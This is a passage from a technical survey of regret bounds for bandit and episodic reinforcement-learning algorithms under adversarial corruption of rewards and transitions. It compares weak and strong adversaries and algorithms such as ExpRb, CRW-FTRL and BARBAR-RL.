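In linear bandits, absorption can fail even against a weak adversary. Suppose each route consists of two links, first A or B and then C or D, and its delay is the sum of the delays on its links. If the four links take 2, 3, 1 and 4 milliseconds, the routes have these delays:

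| Route | True delay | Link A slowed by 5 | Only the report for AC raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| AD | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| BC | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BD | 7 | 7 | 7 |

For any link delays, AC and BD have the same total delay as AD and BC. Slowing link A preserves this equality, so an algorithm for changing linear rewards can treat the result as a new set of link delays. Raising only the reported delay for AC breaks the equality, making the totals 15 and 10. No set of link delays produces these four reports, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply.

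Zhao and Tan define corruption as a change to the reward vector, which is the kind that can be treated as part of the true rewards' own change from round to round. Liu and colleagues allow any change to any action's reward. The two definitions are equivalent in a multi-armed bandit, because each arm has its own coordinate in the reward vector, so any set of changes to the arms' rewards is also a change to the vector.

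The learner could treat every route as a separate arm and use EXP3.P, but it would lose the benefit of the linear structure. With 20 such choices between two links, there are 40 links and about a million routes. Over a million rounds, √(KT) is about a million, which guarantees nothing. A linear bound of order √(dT log K) is about 24,000.

### How one false reward comes to count as a hundred

Against a strong adversary with fixed means, SE-WR relied on the fact that a budget of C can shift an average of N rewards by at most C/N. When the true rewards change, that average may be the wrong quantity to estimate. If a route is fast in the first half of the game and slow in the second, a learner that uses it mainly in the first half will observe an average delay lower than the route's average over the whole game. The learner also can't safely drop a route for good, because it may become the best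 one later.

Importance weighting avoids both problems, but it scales up false rewards as well as genuine ones. If the learner draws an arm with probability 0.01, the weighting multiplies the observed reward by 100, so erasing a reward of 1 lowers the arm's estimated total by 100.

For a weak adversary, the multiplication cancels out on average, because a change planned before the draw has only a 0.01 probability of taking effect. A strong adversary can wait until the arm is drawn, so with a budget of 20 it can take 2,000 off the arm's estimated total. Over 10,000 rounds, this lowers the arm's estimated reward by an average of 0.2 per round.

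Forced exploration, as in the version of EXP3 that gives every arm a minimum probability, limits the multiplication but adds regret of order √(KCT). Bonuses for vulnerable arms add less regret.

### ExpRb: bonuses for arms that become easier to attack

Yang and colleagues study K arms whose clean rewards an opponent fixes before play. A strong adversary sees the drawn arm and its clean reward before changing it, and the learner knows the budget C. Their algorithm, ExpRb, modifies EXP3. For each arm it keeps a record q, which starts at 1 and roughly tracks the lowest probability with which the learner has drawn that arm. In each round, the learner takes these steps:

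1. Draw an arm from the EXP3 distribution, mixed with a little uniform exploration. Let p be the probability of the drawn arm.
2. If p is below the arm's record q, add a bonus of C(1 − p/q) to the observed reward, or 1 if that is smaller.
3. Lower q to p, or to (1 − 1/C)q if that is higher.
4. Divide the observed reward plus any bonus by p, and update the arm's weight as in EXP3.

The bonus matches the extra damage that the lower probability makes possible. Suppose C is 20 and an arm's probability falls by 2%, from 0.1 to 0.098. The adversary could previously take 20/0.1 = 200 off the arm's estimated total, and can now take 20/0.098 ≈ 204.1. The bonus is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and dividing it by 0.098 raises the estimate by 4.1, which equals the increase. When the bonus reaches its cap of 1, it is enough to offset any single false reward.

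If the arm's probability falls gradually from 1 to 0.01, the bonuses raise its estimated total by 20 × (100 − 1) = 1,980, which covers all but 20 of the possible damage of 2,000. Before they are divided by p, the bonuses add up to at most 20 × ln 100, or about 92. The regret bound includes this smaller total because the learner's estimated earnings include bonuses that it never receives.

The adversary could also inflate the rewards of a bad arm, but this does less harm. The EXP3 analysis compares the best arm's estimated total with the rewards the learner observed. An inflated reward raises the learner's observed total by only the size of the change, without the factor 1/p. Together, these changes add at most C to the regret.

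The expected regret of ExpRb is of order

√(KT log K) + KC log T.

The corruption term matches the lower bound of order KC for strong adversaries, up to the logarithm. With ten arms, a corruption budget of 20 and a million rounds, the term is about 2,800 without constants, while the regret from forced exploration, √(KCT), is about 14,000. Yang and colleagues compare the best arm's clean rewards with the learner's corrupted ones, which fits an attacker that really slows the data down. Using clean rewards for both changes the regret by at most C.

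In the simulations, the attacker set the best arm's reward to zero whenever the learner chose it, until the budget ran out. With a budget of order √T, EXP3 did much worse, while ExpRb's regret remained sublinear.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a learner whose regret is of order √T without an attack, and who doesn't know about the attack, can suffer nearly linear regret under a sublinear budget. They leave open whether knowing that an attacker exists, but not the budget, is enough to guarantee sublinear regret. The earlier two-world argument implies that it is not, because no single learner can have sublinear regret under every sublinear budget.

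### A growing bonus for linear bandits

Liu and colleagues obtained the first regret bounds that grow linearly with C∞ or C for linear rewards that change from round to round. Their algorithm for weak adversaries uses follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), as do EXP3 and Tsallis-INF. In each round, the learner picks the sampling distribution that maximises estimated total reward minus a penalty, or regulariser, that stops the distribution from concentrating on a few actions too soon.

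Let G_t be the average of aaᵀ under the sampling distribution in round t, and ε_t the largest change planned for any action. The corruption shifts the estimated reward of an action u by at most

ε_t × √(uᵀG_t⁻¹u)

on average. With fixed rewards, Randomized Phased Elimination kept the square root below √d for every surviving action by drawing from a G-optimal design. A learner facing changing rewards has to favour actions with good records, and the action that turns out best may lie in a direction that it has hardly covered.

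The remedy is again a bonus for poorly covered actions. In an earlier method by Zimmert and Lattimore, the bonus for u in each round is α × uᵀG_t⁻¹u, where α is a constant. Averaged over the learner's own draws, this comes to αd per round, or αdT in total. Even with the best α, the corruption then adds regret of order

√(dT × the sum of ε_t²).

With 100 features and 100 changes of size 1 in a million rounds, this is 100,000. The target, √d × C∞, is only 1,000.

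Liu and colleagues avoid adding the whole bonus in every round. The learner keeps a matrix B_t, which starts at zero, and in each round enlarges it just enough to be at least as large as G_t⁻¹ in every direction. Geometrically, the learner replaces the ellipsoid described by B_t with the smallest one that contains both it and the ellipsoid for G_t⁻¹. The bonus for u is α times the increase in uᵀB_tu, so the learner adds a bonus only when it covers some direction less well than in any earlier round.

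Let b be the final value of uᵀB_tu. The bonuses for u add up to αb, and the corruption can lower its estimated total by at most C∞√b on average. The difference is

C∞√b − αb ≤ C∞²/(4α),

whatever b is. The learner's own bonuses average only αd in total, up to logarithms. The reason is the same as for ExpRb. If the coverage of a direction falls from g to h, the cost is proportional to 1 − h/g, and these costs add up to a logarithm. Choosing α of order C∞/√d makes both terms of order √d × C∞. With the ordinary regret included, the bound is

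d√T + √d × C∞,

up to logarithms and with high probability. This is the same order as for fixed rewards.

The bonus and the sampling distribution depend on each other, so the learner has to solve for both at once, and there may be no efficient way to do this. A version that avoids this problem has a corruption term of order dC∞, up to logarithms. A 2024 paper by Jin and colleagues extends the method of Wei and colleagues to changing rewards, which removes the need to know C∞ but multiplies the regret bound by about log T.

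### Clipped sampling against a strong adversary

When the adversary sees the drawn action a, the shift in the estimate for u has two factors besides the size of the change:

√(uᵀG_t⁻¹u) × √(aᵀG_t⁻¹a).

The bonus matrix can handle the factor for u. But the factor for a can be as large as 1/√p when the learner draws a with probability p, so the adversary can wait for a rarely drawn action.

Liu and colleagues keep this factor small by restricting what the learner plays. The learner draws from a continuous distribution over all the actions and the points between them, with a density that grows exponentially with the estimated total reward. If the factor exceeds √d times a logarithm at the point drawn, the learner discards that point and draws again. The distribution's shape makes such points rare, so discarding them changes the distribution very little.

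The learner can do this even if only separate actions are available. To play a point halfway between two actions, it picks one of them by coin toss but calculates as if it had played the halfway point. The adversary sees the result of the toss, but a false reward's influence depends on the halfway point.

With the second factor limited to order √d, the corruption term becomes dC, which matches the lower bound. But the regret without corruption gets worse. The bonus uᵀB_tu is quadratic in u, and to make it linear, the learner has to work in a space of about d² dimensions. The total regret is of order

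√(d³T) + dC,

up to logarithms. With 100 features and a million rounds, √(d³T) is a million, so the bound guarantees nothing even if C is zero. The standard bound without corruption, d√T, is 100,000. Liu and colleagues left open whether d√T + dC was achievable.

### CRW-FTRL

In October 2026, Di and Gu showed that it is. According to their paper, the AI models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy and did the detailed derivations, while the two researchers formulated the problem, guided the work and audited the proofs. The algorithm, CRW-FTRL, works with K separate actions, so it doesn't need the larger space. It changes the estimator so that the influence of a false reward no longer depends on which action the learner drew.

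Each action i gets a number r_i ≥ 1, called its radius. If the learner draws action j, the observed reward enters the estimate for action i with weight

k(i, j) = x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j / r_j, where G = the sum over actions of (p_l/r_l) × x_l x_lᵀ.

Here x_i is the vector of action i after a fixed change of coordinates, and p_l is the probability of drawing action l. Dividing by r_j gives less weight to observations of vulnerable actions. The same radii appear in G, so without corruption the estimates are still correct on average.

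The algorithm chooses the radii so that x_iᵀG⁻¹x_i ≤ r_i² for every action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|k(i, j)| ≤ √(x_iᵀG⁻¹x_i) × √(x_jᵀG⁻¹x_j) / r_j ≤ r_i × r_j / r_j = r_i.

So a false reward of size c shifts the estimate for action i by at most c × r_i, whichever action the adversary waited for. A further correction raises this limit to 3c × r_i but makes the same false reward change the learner's own average estimate by exactly c.

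The radii can be large. In a multi-armed bandit, the condition requires r_i to be at least 1/p_i, so one false reward can still count as a hundred. But the algorithm never lets a radius shrink, so the total damage to action i is at most 3C times its final radius. The regulariser includes a bonus of at least 3C × r_i, which cancels this damage. As in ExpRb, growth in a radius adds to the learner's regret only in proportion to the action's probability. The algorithm chooses the radii and the sampling distribution together, which keeps the added regret to order dC, up to logarithms.

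With high probability, the regret is of order

√(dT log K) + dC,

up to further logarithms. This holds even if the opponent that chooses the clean rewards reacts to past play. For the d axis actions, which form a multi-armed bandit, it gives √(KT) + KC, so it extends the result of Yang and colleagues beyond rewards that an opponent fixes in advance.

If there are infinitely many actions, the learner can choose from a fine grid of them. The number of grid points, K, is exponential in d, so log K is about d log T, and the bound becomes d√T + dC. So for a fixed action set, the worst-case regret against each type of adversary, weak or strong, has the same order whether the rewards change or stay fixed.

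| Problem | Adversary | Algorithm | Regret, without logarithms | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K arms | weak | EXP3.P | √(KT) + C∞ | unknown |
| K arms | strong | ExpRb | √(KT) + KC | known |
| Linear | weak | FTRL with growing bonus | d√T + √d × C∞ | known, or unknown with an extra log T |
| Linear | strong | clipped exponential weights | √(d³T) + dC | known |
| Linear | strong | CRW-FTRL | d√T + dC | known |

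The constants in Di and Gu's theorem are large. With 50 actions in 5 dimensions, a million rounds and δ = 1%, the bound is about 1.36 million even without corruption, while the regret cannot exceed 2 million. With a billion rounds, the bound falls to about 6% of the number of rounds, and each unit of corruption adds about 840 to it.

### The search for an efficient algorithm

CRW-FTRL is not practical for general action sets. With 100 features and a million rounds, the grid can have up to 10^630 points. Even with a short list of actions, the learner has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round. Di and Gu leave open how to solve it efficiently with a guarantee, and whether the method extends to action sets that change between rounds.

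Liu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that handles strong adversaries, with regret of order d³√T + d^(5/2) × C. With only ten features (d = 10) and a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), the first term is a million.

Cheng and colleagues analyse SCRiBLe, which is efficient and has a smaller first term, d√T, when the action set is a ball. The algorithm plays random points around a centre, which it keeps away from the edge of the action set because estimates near the edge are very sensitive to false losses. A relative margin of δ adds regret of order δT and limits the damage from corruption to order dC/δ. This is the same trade-off as in forced exploration, and it leads to the term d√(TC) in their bound. Their theorems set δ = C/T, which would make the bound linear in T, but δ = √(C/T) gives the order they state. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, this term is 100,000,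 while dC is 1,000.

Their budget is also more restrictive than C. Although the adversary acts after seeing the action, the definition requires the total perturbation to stay below the budget for every sequence of actions the learner might have played. If the perturbation functions are fixed in advance, the largest such total is C∞. This definition suits their regret, which counts perturbed losses and so includes perturbations to the best action in rounds when the learner played another action.

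## What does the order of moves mean when the learner follows a policy through an episode?

A bandit learner makes one choice per round. In episodic reinforcement learning, each round is an episode of H steps. At every step the learner sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Both the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action. After H steps the learner goes back to the start. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

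Suppose each visitor to an online shop opens five pages in turn. The state is which of ten kinds of page the visitor is on, and the shop chooses one of two offers to show there. The offer affects whether the visitor buys something, which is the reward, and which page the visitor opens next. The shop doesn't know the probabilities of the next pages, called transition probabilities, so it has to learn them along with the mean rewards.

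A policy assigns an action to every state at every step. Its value is its average total reward per episode, and its gap is the best policy's value minus its own. Regret is the sum of the gaps of the policies the learner follows over T episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are A^(SH) policies, which for the shop is 2^50, or about 10^15.

An adversary can now falsify both rewards and transitions. A bot can fake a purchase, and it can also open pages that a genuine visitor wouldn't have opened. Chen and colleagues measure the two kinds of corruption separately, with totals that work like C∞. Their reward total, Cr, takes the largest change to the mean reward of any state and action at each step, and adds these up over all steps and episodes. Their transition total, Cp, does the same for the transition probabilities, so diverting a visitor with certainty from one page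 to another counts as 2.

### Three moments to commit

An adversary that reacts to earlier episodes can commit to its changes at one of three moments:

- before the episode, knowing at most the probabilities with which the learner will draw each policy
- after the learner has drawn its policy, but before the first step
- at each step, after seeing the current state and action.

Suppose that in 10% of episodes the shop draws a policy that puts offer B on the checkout page, and that visitors reach that page in 5% of those episodes. Offer B always earns a reward of 1 there, and the adversary wants it to look worthless for 10,000 episodes.

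| The adversary commits | Episodes in which it plans a change | Total corruption |
|---|---|---|
| before the episode | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| after the policy is drawn | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| after seeing the state and action | about 50 | about 50 |

The shop sees the same rewards in all three cases. If the shop chose its policy by a fixed rule, the adversary would know the policy in advance, so the first two moments would be equivalent. Acting at the third moment would still require less corruption, because nobody knows beforehand which pages a visitor will reach.

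This second source of chance protects the learner less than it seems to. The totals count only the largest change at each step, so an early mover can change the rewards on all ten pages without adding more to the totals than the largest single change would. It can make a whole policy look bad, whichever page the visitor is on, by lowering the reward of the offer that policy makes on each page.

Chen and colleagues call the first adversary "non-cheated" and the other two "cheated", although the table shows that those two can differ greatly in how much they harm the learner.

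### Drawing a policy instead of an arm

The dilution argument for bandits also applies here if we treat each policy as an arm. Suppose the learner draws a policy with probability q, and the adversary plans to change that policy's value in this episode. The change is at most the episode's reward corruption plus H times its transition corruption, because corrupting the first transition may make the learner miss the rewards of all later steps. If the adversary commits before the draw, on average only a fraction q of the planned change reaches the learner's data on that policy, as in BARBAR. An adversary that sees the drawn policy before acting can save its budget for the episodes in which the learner follows the policy it wants to corrupt.

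But the learner can't just run a bandit algorithm on the policies. With 10^15 arms and a million episodes, √(KT) is over 30 billion, while the shop can lose at most 5 million. The learner has to share information between policies, using a visit to the checkout page to learn about every policy that might lead there. This is hard to do without giving up the protection of the random draw.

### Why simple elimination gets lost

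Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) were the first to study corruption of both rewards and transitions in this setting, in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*. Before each episode, the learner commits to a randomised policy, which is a distribution over deterministic ones. Their adversary is weak. It decides whether and how to corrupt the episode after seeing this distribution and everything the learner observed in earlier episodes, but without seeing which deterministic policy the learner draws.

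In bandits, a learner can do well by choosing uniformly at random among the arms it hasn't yet eliminated. Lykouris and colleagues show that this fails in episodes even without an adversary. For example, an episode might be a walk through a row of 20 rooms with two doors each. One door leads to the next room and the other to a dead end, and only the correct door in the last room pays a reward of 1. The learner sees only zeros until it finds the reward, so it has no reason to eliminate any door before then. Choosing at random, it gets all 20 doors right about once in a million episodes.

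Such a learner loses at least T/8 if T is at most A^H/4, which here means at least 32,768 over 262,144 episodes. A learner that knew each door always leads to the same place could return to the furthest room it had reached and try the other door, so it would need only about 20 failed episodes.

Optimistic algorithms explore deliberately. They work backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each action and adding a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. The bonuses for unexplored actions late in the episode raise the estimated value of the earlier actions that lead to them, so the learner takes those earlier actions to reach the unexplored ones. But an adversary can mislead optimistic algorithms as easily as it misleads UCB.

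Lykouris and colleagues combine the two approaches in an algorithm called SUPERVISED.C. As in multi-layer elimination, it runs about log T copies side by side, and the more robust copies receive less of the data. Each copy chooses optimistically among the actions that the more robust copies have not ruled out.

In episodes, a robust copy can correct a faster one only in states it has data on, and its own policy may never reach the states the faster copy visits. The learner therefore starts each episode with the fastest copy and, at every step, has a small chance of handing over to a more robust one. This gives the robust copies data from the states the fast copies lead to. The learner assigns the episode's data to the last copy that acted. The protection depends on the adversary not knowing the schedule of handovers when it commits.

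If C is the number of corrupted episodes and at least 1, the regret is of order

C × min(√(SAT), G) + SAC² + S²AC,

up to logarithms and powers of H. G is a measure of difficulty that is small when good and bad actions differ clearly in every state. C multiplies √T for the same reason as in multi-layer elimination. With the shop's ten pages and two offers, a million episodes and C = 100, the first term can reach about 450,000 and the second is 200,000, before the powers of H.

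A learner that knows C can do better with a single optimistic copy. Lykouris and colleagues add a term of order CH²/N to the bonus of an action that the learner has taken N times in a given state. The regret is then of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, again up to logarithms and powers of H. They state this for their weak adversary. But the wider bonus relies only on a count of the false observations, as in SE-WR, so the argument should also work if the adversary sees every action before it moves.

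### BARBAR-RL

Chen and colleagues removed the √T multiplier for learners that don't know the budget. Their algorithm BARBAR-RL, designed for the non-cheated adversary, treats policies as BARBAR treats arms. In each epoch it sorts the policies into groups with similar estimated gaps, and in each episode it draws a group at random, with higher probability for groups with small gaps.

Each group has its own estimation routine, which evaluates all the group's policies from shared data. For every state and action, the routine keeps a list of the rewards and next states it has observed. To evaluate a policy, it simulates episodes by taking unused entries from these lists. If the lists run out too often, and only then, the learner follows the policy for a while to refill them. Each refill roughly doubles the list for some state and action, so the learner has to follow on the order of SA log(H²SA/ε)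 policies, where ε is the required accuracy. For the shop with ε = 0.01, this is about 300 policies out of 10^15.

The learner draws a group of policies at random, much as a bandit learner draws an arm. If the adversary plans a total corruption of C during an epoch of N episodes, the error from reward corruption is of order C/N for every policy, no matter how rarely the learner tries that policy's group. As in BARBAR, early mistakes have less effect in later epochs.

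Corrupted transitions can also disrupt the routine itself. The limit on refills depends on a policy leading to the same states with the same probabilities each time. If an adversary keeps changing those probabilities, the simulations keep running out of data and the routine doesn't finish on schedule. The learner then throws away the data and restarts the epoch, still using the estimated gaps from the previous epoch. An adversary can exploit this by corrupting those estimates and then forcing repeated restarts, so that the learner keeps making the same mistakes.

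The resulting bound is of order

min(√T, 1/Δ) + (1 + Cp)(Cp + Cr),

where Δ is the smallest nonzero gap of any policy, and factors of S, A, H and logarithms are left out. The last part reflects the restarts. The damage from one set of bad estimates is of order Cp + Cr, and the adversary pays for each repetition with transition corruption.

### Elimination against the cheated adversary

Once the adversary sees the policy, drawing groups at random no longer dilutes anything. For this case Chen and colleagues use brute policy elimination, which permanently drops policies whose estimated value is too low. It uses the same estimation routine, with a margin wide enough to keep the best policy as long as Cp + Cr is at most of order √(HT). The regret is of order

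√T + (Cp + Cr)².

As in the bandit bound of order √T + C², the square comes from assuming a budget of about √T when the true budget is unknown, and it has little to do with episodes.

The corruption terms of the two bounds, without the other factors, compare as follows:

| Cp | Cr | BARBAR-RL, early mover | Brute policy elimination, late mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
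| 10 | 1,000 | 11,110 | 1,020,100 |
| 100 | 100 | 20,200 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

Drawing policies at random therefore helps greatly when the adversary corrupts only rewards but hardly helps when it corrupts only transitions. The last two rows also suggest that the weakness comes from BARBAR-RL's restarts and is not unavoidable against an adversary that moves early, and later work confirmed this.

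Neither algorithm is practical, because the learner has to simulate every policy separately. At a million policies per second, one pass through the shop's policies would take about 36 years. SUPERVISED.C avoids this by working backwards through the states, without listing the policies.

### Linear bounds for an early mover

Wei and colleagues proved a bound that is linear in both kinds of corruption for a learner that doesn't know the budget. Their adversary chooses its corruption based on the history of earlier episodes, before the learner draws a policy. As described earlier, the learner draws one of several copies with different guesses at the budget. In the episodic case, each copy can be Lykouris and colleagues' optimistic algorithm with wider bonuses. The learner uses the copy it draws for the whole episode, so drawing a copy amounts to drawing a policy.

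The regret is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, up to logarithms and powers of H, where C now combines reward and transition corruption. Ignoring S, A and H, a corruption budget of 1,000 over a million episodes gives a bound of about 2,000, while the bounds of Lykouris and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are as large as the number of episodes. The learner also doesn't need to list the policies.

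The second version described earlier, with regret of order min(√T, 1/Δ) + C, again requires a single best policy, because Δ is the best policy's lead over every other. This condition is hard to meet in episodes. In the example with the rooms, the best policy never enters a dead end, so a policy that differs from it only in what it does there has the same value. The lead is then zero, and only the √T version of the bound remains. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a learner can achieve regret of order min(√T, G) + C, which uses the less strict measure G.

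### Uncertainty weighting for a late mover

When there are too many states to list, the learner has to generalise across them. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends the weights of CW-OFUL, which discount uncertain observations, to episodes and to nonlinear models. The adversary is strong because it chooses the corruption after seeing the action.

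The learner works backwards from the last step. For each step, it fits a model that predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Either a false reward or a false next state makes the regression target wrong, so one set of weights deals with both.

If rewards and transitions are linear in d features and the total reward per episode is at most 1, the regret is of order

√(d³H²T) + dHC,

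up to logarithms, for a learner that knows the budget C. For nonlinear models, the eluder dimension takes the place of d in the corruption term. It measures how many observations in a row can each be unpredictable from the earlier ones.

As formally defined, the budget must cover every sequence of states and actions that the learner might have visited, which makes it closer to C∞ than to C. But Ye and colleagues note that if regret is measured in clean rewards, the budget only has to cover the sequence the learner actually visited. The bound then holds for a strong adversary in the full sense.

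When the budget is unknown, the same paper has the learner pick a guess such as √T against a strong adversary, with no guarantee if the actual corruption exceeds that guess. Against a weak adversary, the learner can run the algorithm inside the method of Wei and colleagues and keep a regret bound that is linear in the corruption.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* uses similar weights against an adversary that flips yes-or-no labels after seeing them. The learner judges a policy by the average of the worst fraction α of its outcomes. It knows the transitions and an upper bound on the number of flips. Without corruption, its regret grows like √(T/α). The weights keep the total effect of C flips proportional to C, whichever labels the adversary flips.

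### Rewards that change in every episode

*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) lets the losses change arbitrarily from episode to episode and puts a budget only on the transitions. Its adversary is oblivious, meaning that it knows the learner's algorithm but fixes all losses and transitions before play. Some budget on the transitions is necessary because, over T episodes of H steps each, arbitrary transitions can cause any learner to have regret of order √(2^H × T), or T if that is smaller. With a million episodes, that is about 32,000 when each episode has 10 steps and a million when each has 20.

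The regret in observed losses is of order √T + Cp, and the learner doesn't need to know Cp. Corrupted losses add nothing to this bound because the learner treats them as ordinary variation, as EXP3.P does in bandits. Converting to clean losses adds terms of order Cp + Cr, so the resulting bound has the same form as that of Wei and colleagues.

The method again uses importance weighting: the learner divides each observed loss by u, an upper estimate of the probability of reaching that state and taking that action. Corrupted transitions can send the learner to a rarely visited state more often than u implies, which inflates the estimated losses there and may lead the learner to avoid a good policy. Jin and colleagues offset this with bonuses proportional to 1/u for that state. The learner can't tell which episodes are corrupted, so it adds the bonuses in the first episodes in which u falls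 within a given range, until they offset the most damage possible within the corruption budget.

A budget describes some faults poorly. If one router in a network misdirects traffic in every episode, Cp grows in proportion to T and all these bounds are useless. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, instead let the transitions be arbitrary at a fixed number m of the H steps. If those steps are consecutive and known, the regret is of order H√(T(SA)^(m+1)), which is exponential in m rather than H. For the shop and a million episodes, one bad step gives a regret of about 100,000 out of a possible 5 million. An adversary gains nothing by waiting to see the current state and action, because it has no budget to save and a transition function already specifies a response to every state and action.

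Other recent work considers corruption of the rewards only. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order U + √(UC), plus a smaller term, where U = H²S⁴A log² T/Δ_min and Δ_min is the smallest gap. The Tsallis-INF bound has the same form, and the argument behind it works only if C includes changes planned for actions the learner didn't take, as it does for a weak adversary. With the shop's numbers and a smallest gap of 0.1, U is nearly a billion, so the bound becomes informative only after hundreds of millions of episodes.

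In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), rewards are corrupted at random. The adversary chooses the value of each corrupted reward, which may depend on the history and the current state and action. It therefore sees the action but can't choose when to corrupt a reward. The learner estimates values from data collected under a fixed policy, and the results concern how fast those estimates converge, not regret.

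The table gives the main regret bounds in terms of T and the corruption only.

| Source | The adversary commits | Budget | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | before the policy is drawn | unknown | C√T + C², with C corrupted episodes |
| Chen and colleagues, BARBAR-RL | before the policy is drawn | unknown | √T + (1 + Cp)(Cp + Cr) |
| Chen and colleagues, brute elimination | after the policy or each action | unknown | √T + (Cp + Cr)² |
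| Wei and colleagues | before the policy is drawn | unknown | √T + C |
| Ye and colleagues | after each action | known | √T + C |
| Jin and colleagues | before play | unknown | √T + Cp, in observed losses |

### Is the late mover provably stronger?

A learner that doesn't know C can guarantee lower regret against a weak adversary than against a strong one. Wei and colleagues guarantee regret of order √T + C against a weak adversary without knowing C. A bandit is an episode with one step, so the impossibility result for unknown budgets applies here too, and no learner can guarantee the same against a strong adversary. The two theorems of Chen and colleagues don't prove this separation, because both are upper bounds and a better algorithm might have closed the gap between them.

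The two-world argument behind that result doesn't depend on false rewards either. Suppose action 1 leads to a state with reward 0.5, while action 2 leads to a state with reward 0 in the first world and a state with reward 1 in the second. Whenever the learner takes action 2 in the second world, a strong adversary diverts it to the state with reward 0. With the same numbers as in the bandit version, the adversary needs at most 2,000 diversions, which count as 4,000 in transition corruption, and the learner again loses at least 499,000.

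When the learner knows the budget, bounds linear in C are possible against both strong and weak adversaries, but the factor multiplying C differs. For example, an episode might have ten actions with two choices each, where every sequence of the first nine leads to its own state and the tenth earns the reward. This is a bandit with 1,024 arms, which is about half of SA. The lower bound for bandits implies that a strong adversary can force a regret of about 511C. If a weak adversary corrupts only the rewards, a learner that knows the tree can run EXP3.P on the 1,024 final choices, and the corruption adds regret only on the order of C∞.

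The results for corrupted transitions are less complete. The bound of Wei and colleagues has the factor SA even though their adversary is weak. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) proves a bound of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC for a known number of corrupted episodes, up to powers of log H and other logarithms, and a matching lower bound. If that lower bound also covers problems with one state and one step, it must assume an adversary that sees the action, because a weak adversary can't force a factor of A in those problems.

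*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) builds a lower bound from a chain of H bandit problems with d actions each, where false transitions hide the good action at each stage. It measures the regret over the first dC/2 visits to the state where the choice matters, which mirrors the lower bound of order KC for strong adversaries. These results don't settle whether an adversary that must commit before the policy is drawn can force the factor SA by corrupting transitions alone.
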